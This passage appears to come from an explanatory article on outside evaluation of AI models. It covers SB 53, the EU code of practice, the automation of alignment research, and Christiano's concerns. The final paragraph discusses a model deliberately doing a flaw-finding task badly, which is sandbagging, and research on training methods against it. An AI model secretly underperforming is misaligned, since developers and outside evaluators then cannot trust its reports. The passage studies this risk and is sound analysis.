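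Laws so far require little outside attack. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but it does not require them to hire any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers who sign it agree to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the second will matter a great deal as long as few people have the necessary skills.

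Developers are also starting to hand alignment research to AI models. ARC was hiring someone in 2026 to automate as much of its work as possible. Models could test far more proposals than people can, but Christiano worries that their strategic and conceptual research may remain "slop" that merely looks good in the short term. He also fears that people may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or raised a false alarm.

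A model asked to find flaws in an alignment method might deliberately do it badly. In June 2026 Anthropic's blog described a framework in which researchers attack training methods meant to stop models from secretly underperforming, including on alignment research. Until such methods work, a developer who reports that its own model found no flaw in its alignment method is asking outsiders to trust the method, the model and the developer. Outsiders could learn more by using a different company's model and, as with ciphers, first testing how well it finds known flaws in proposals.
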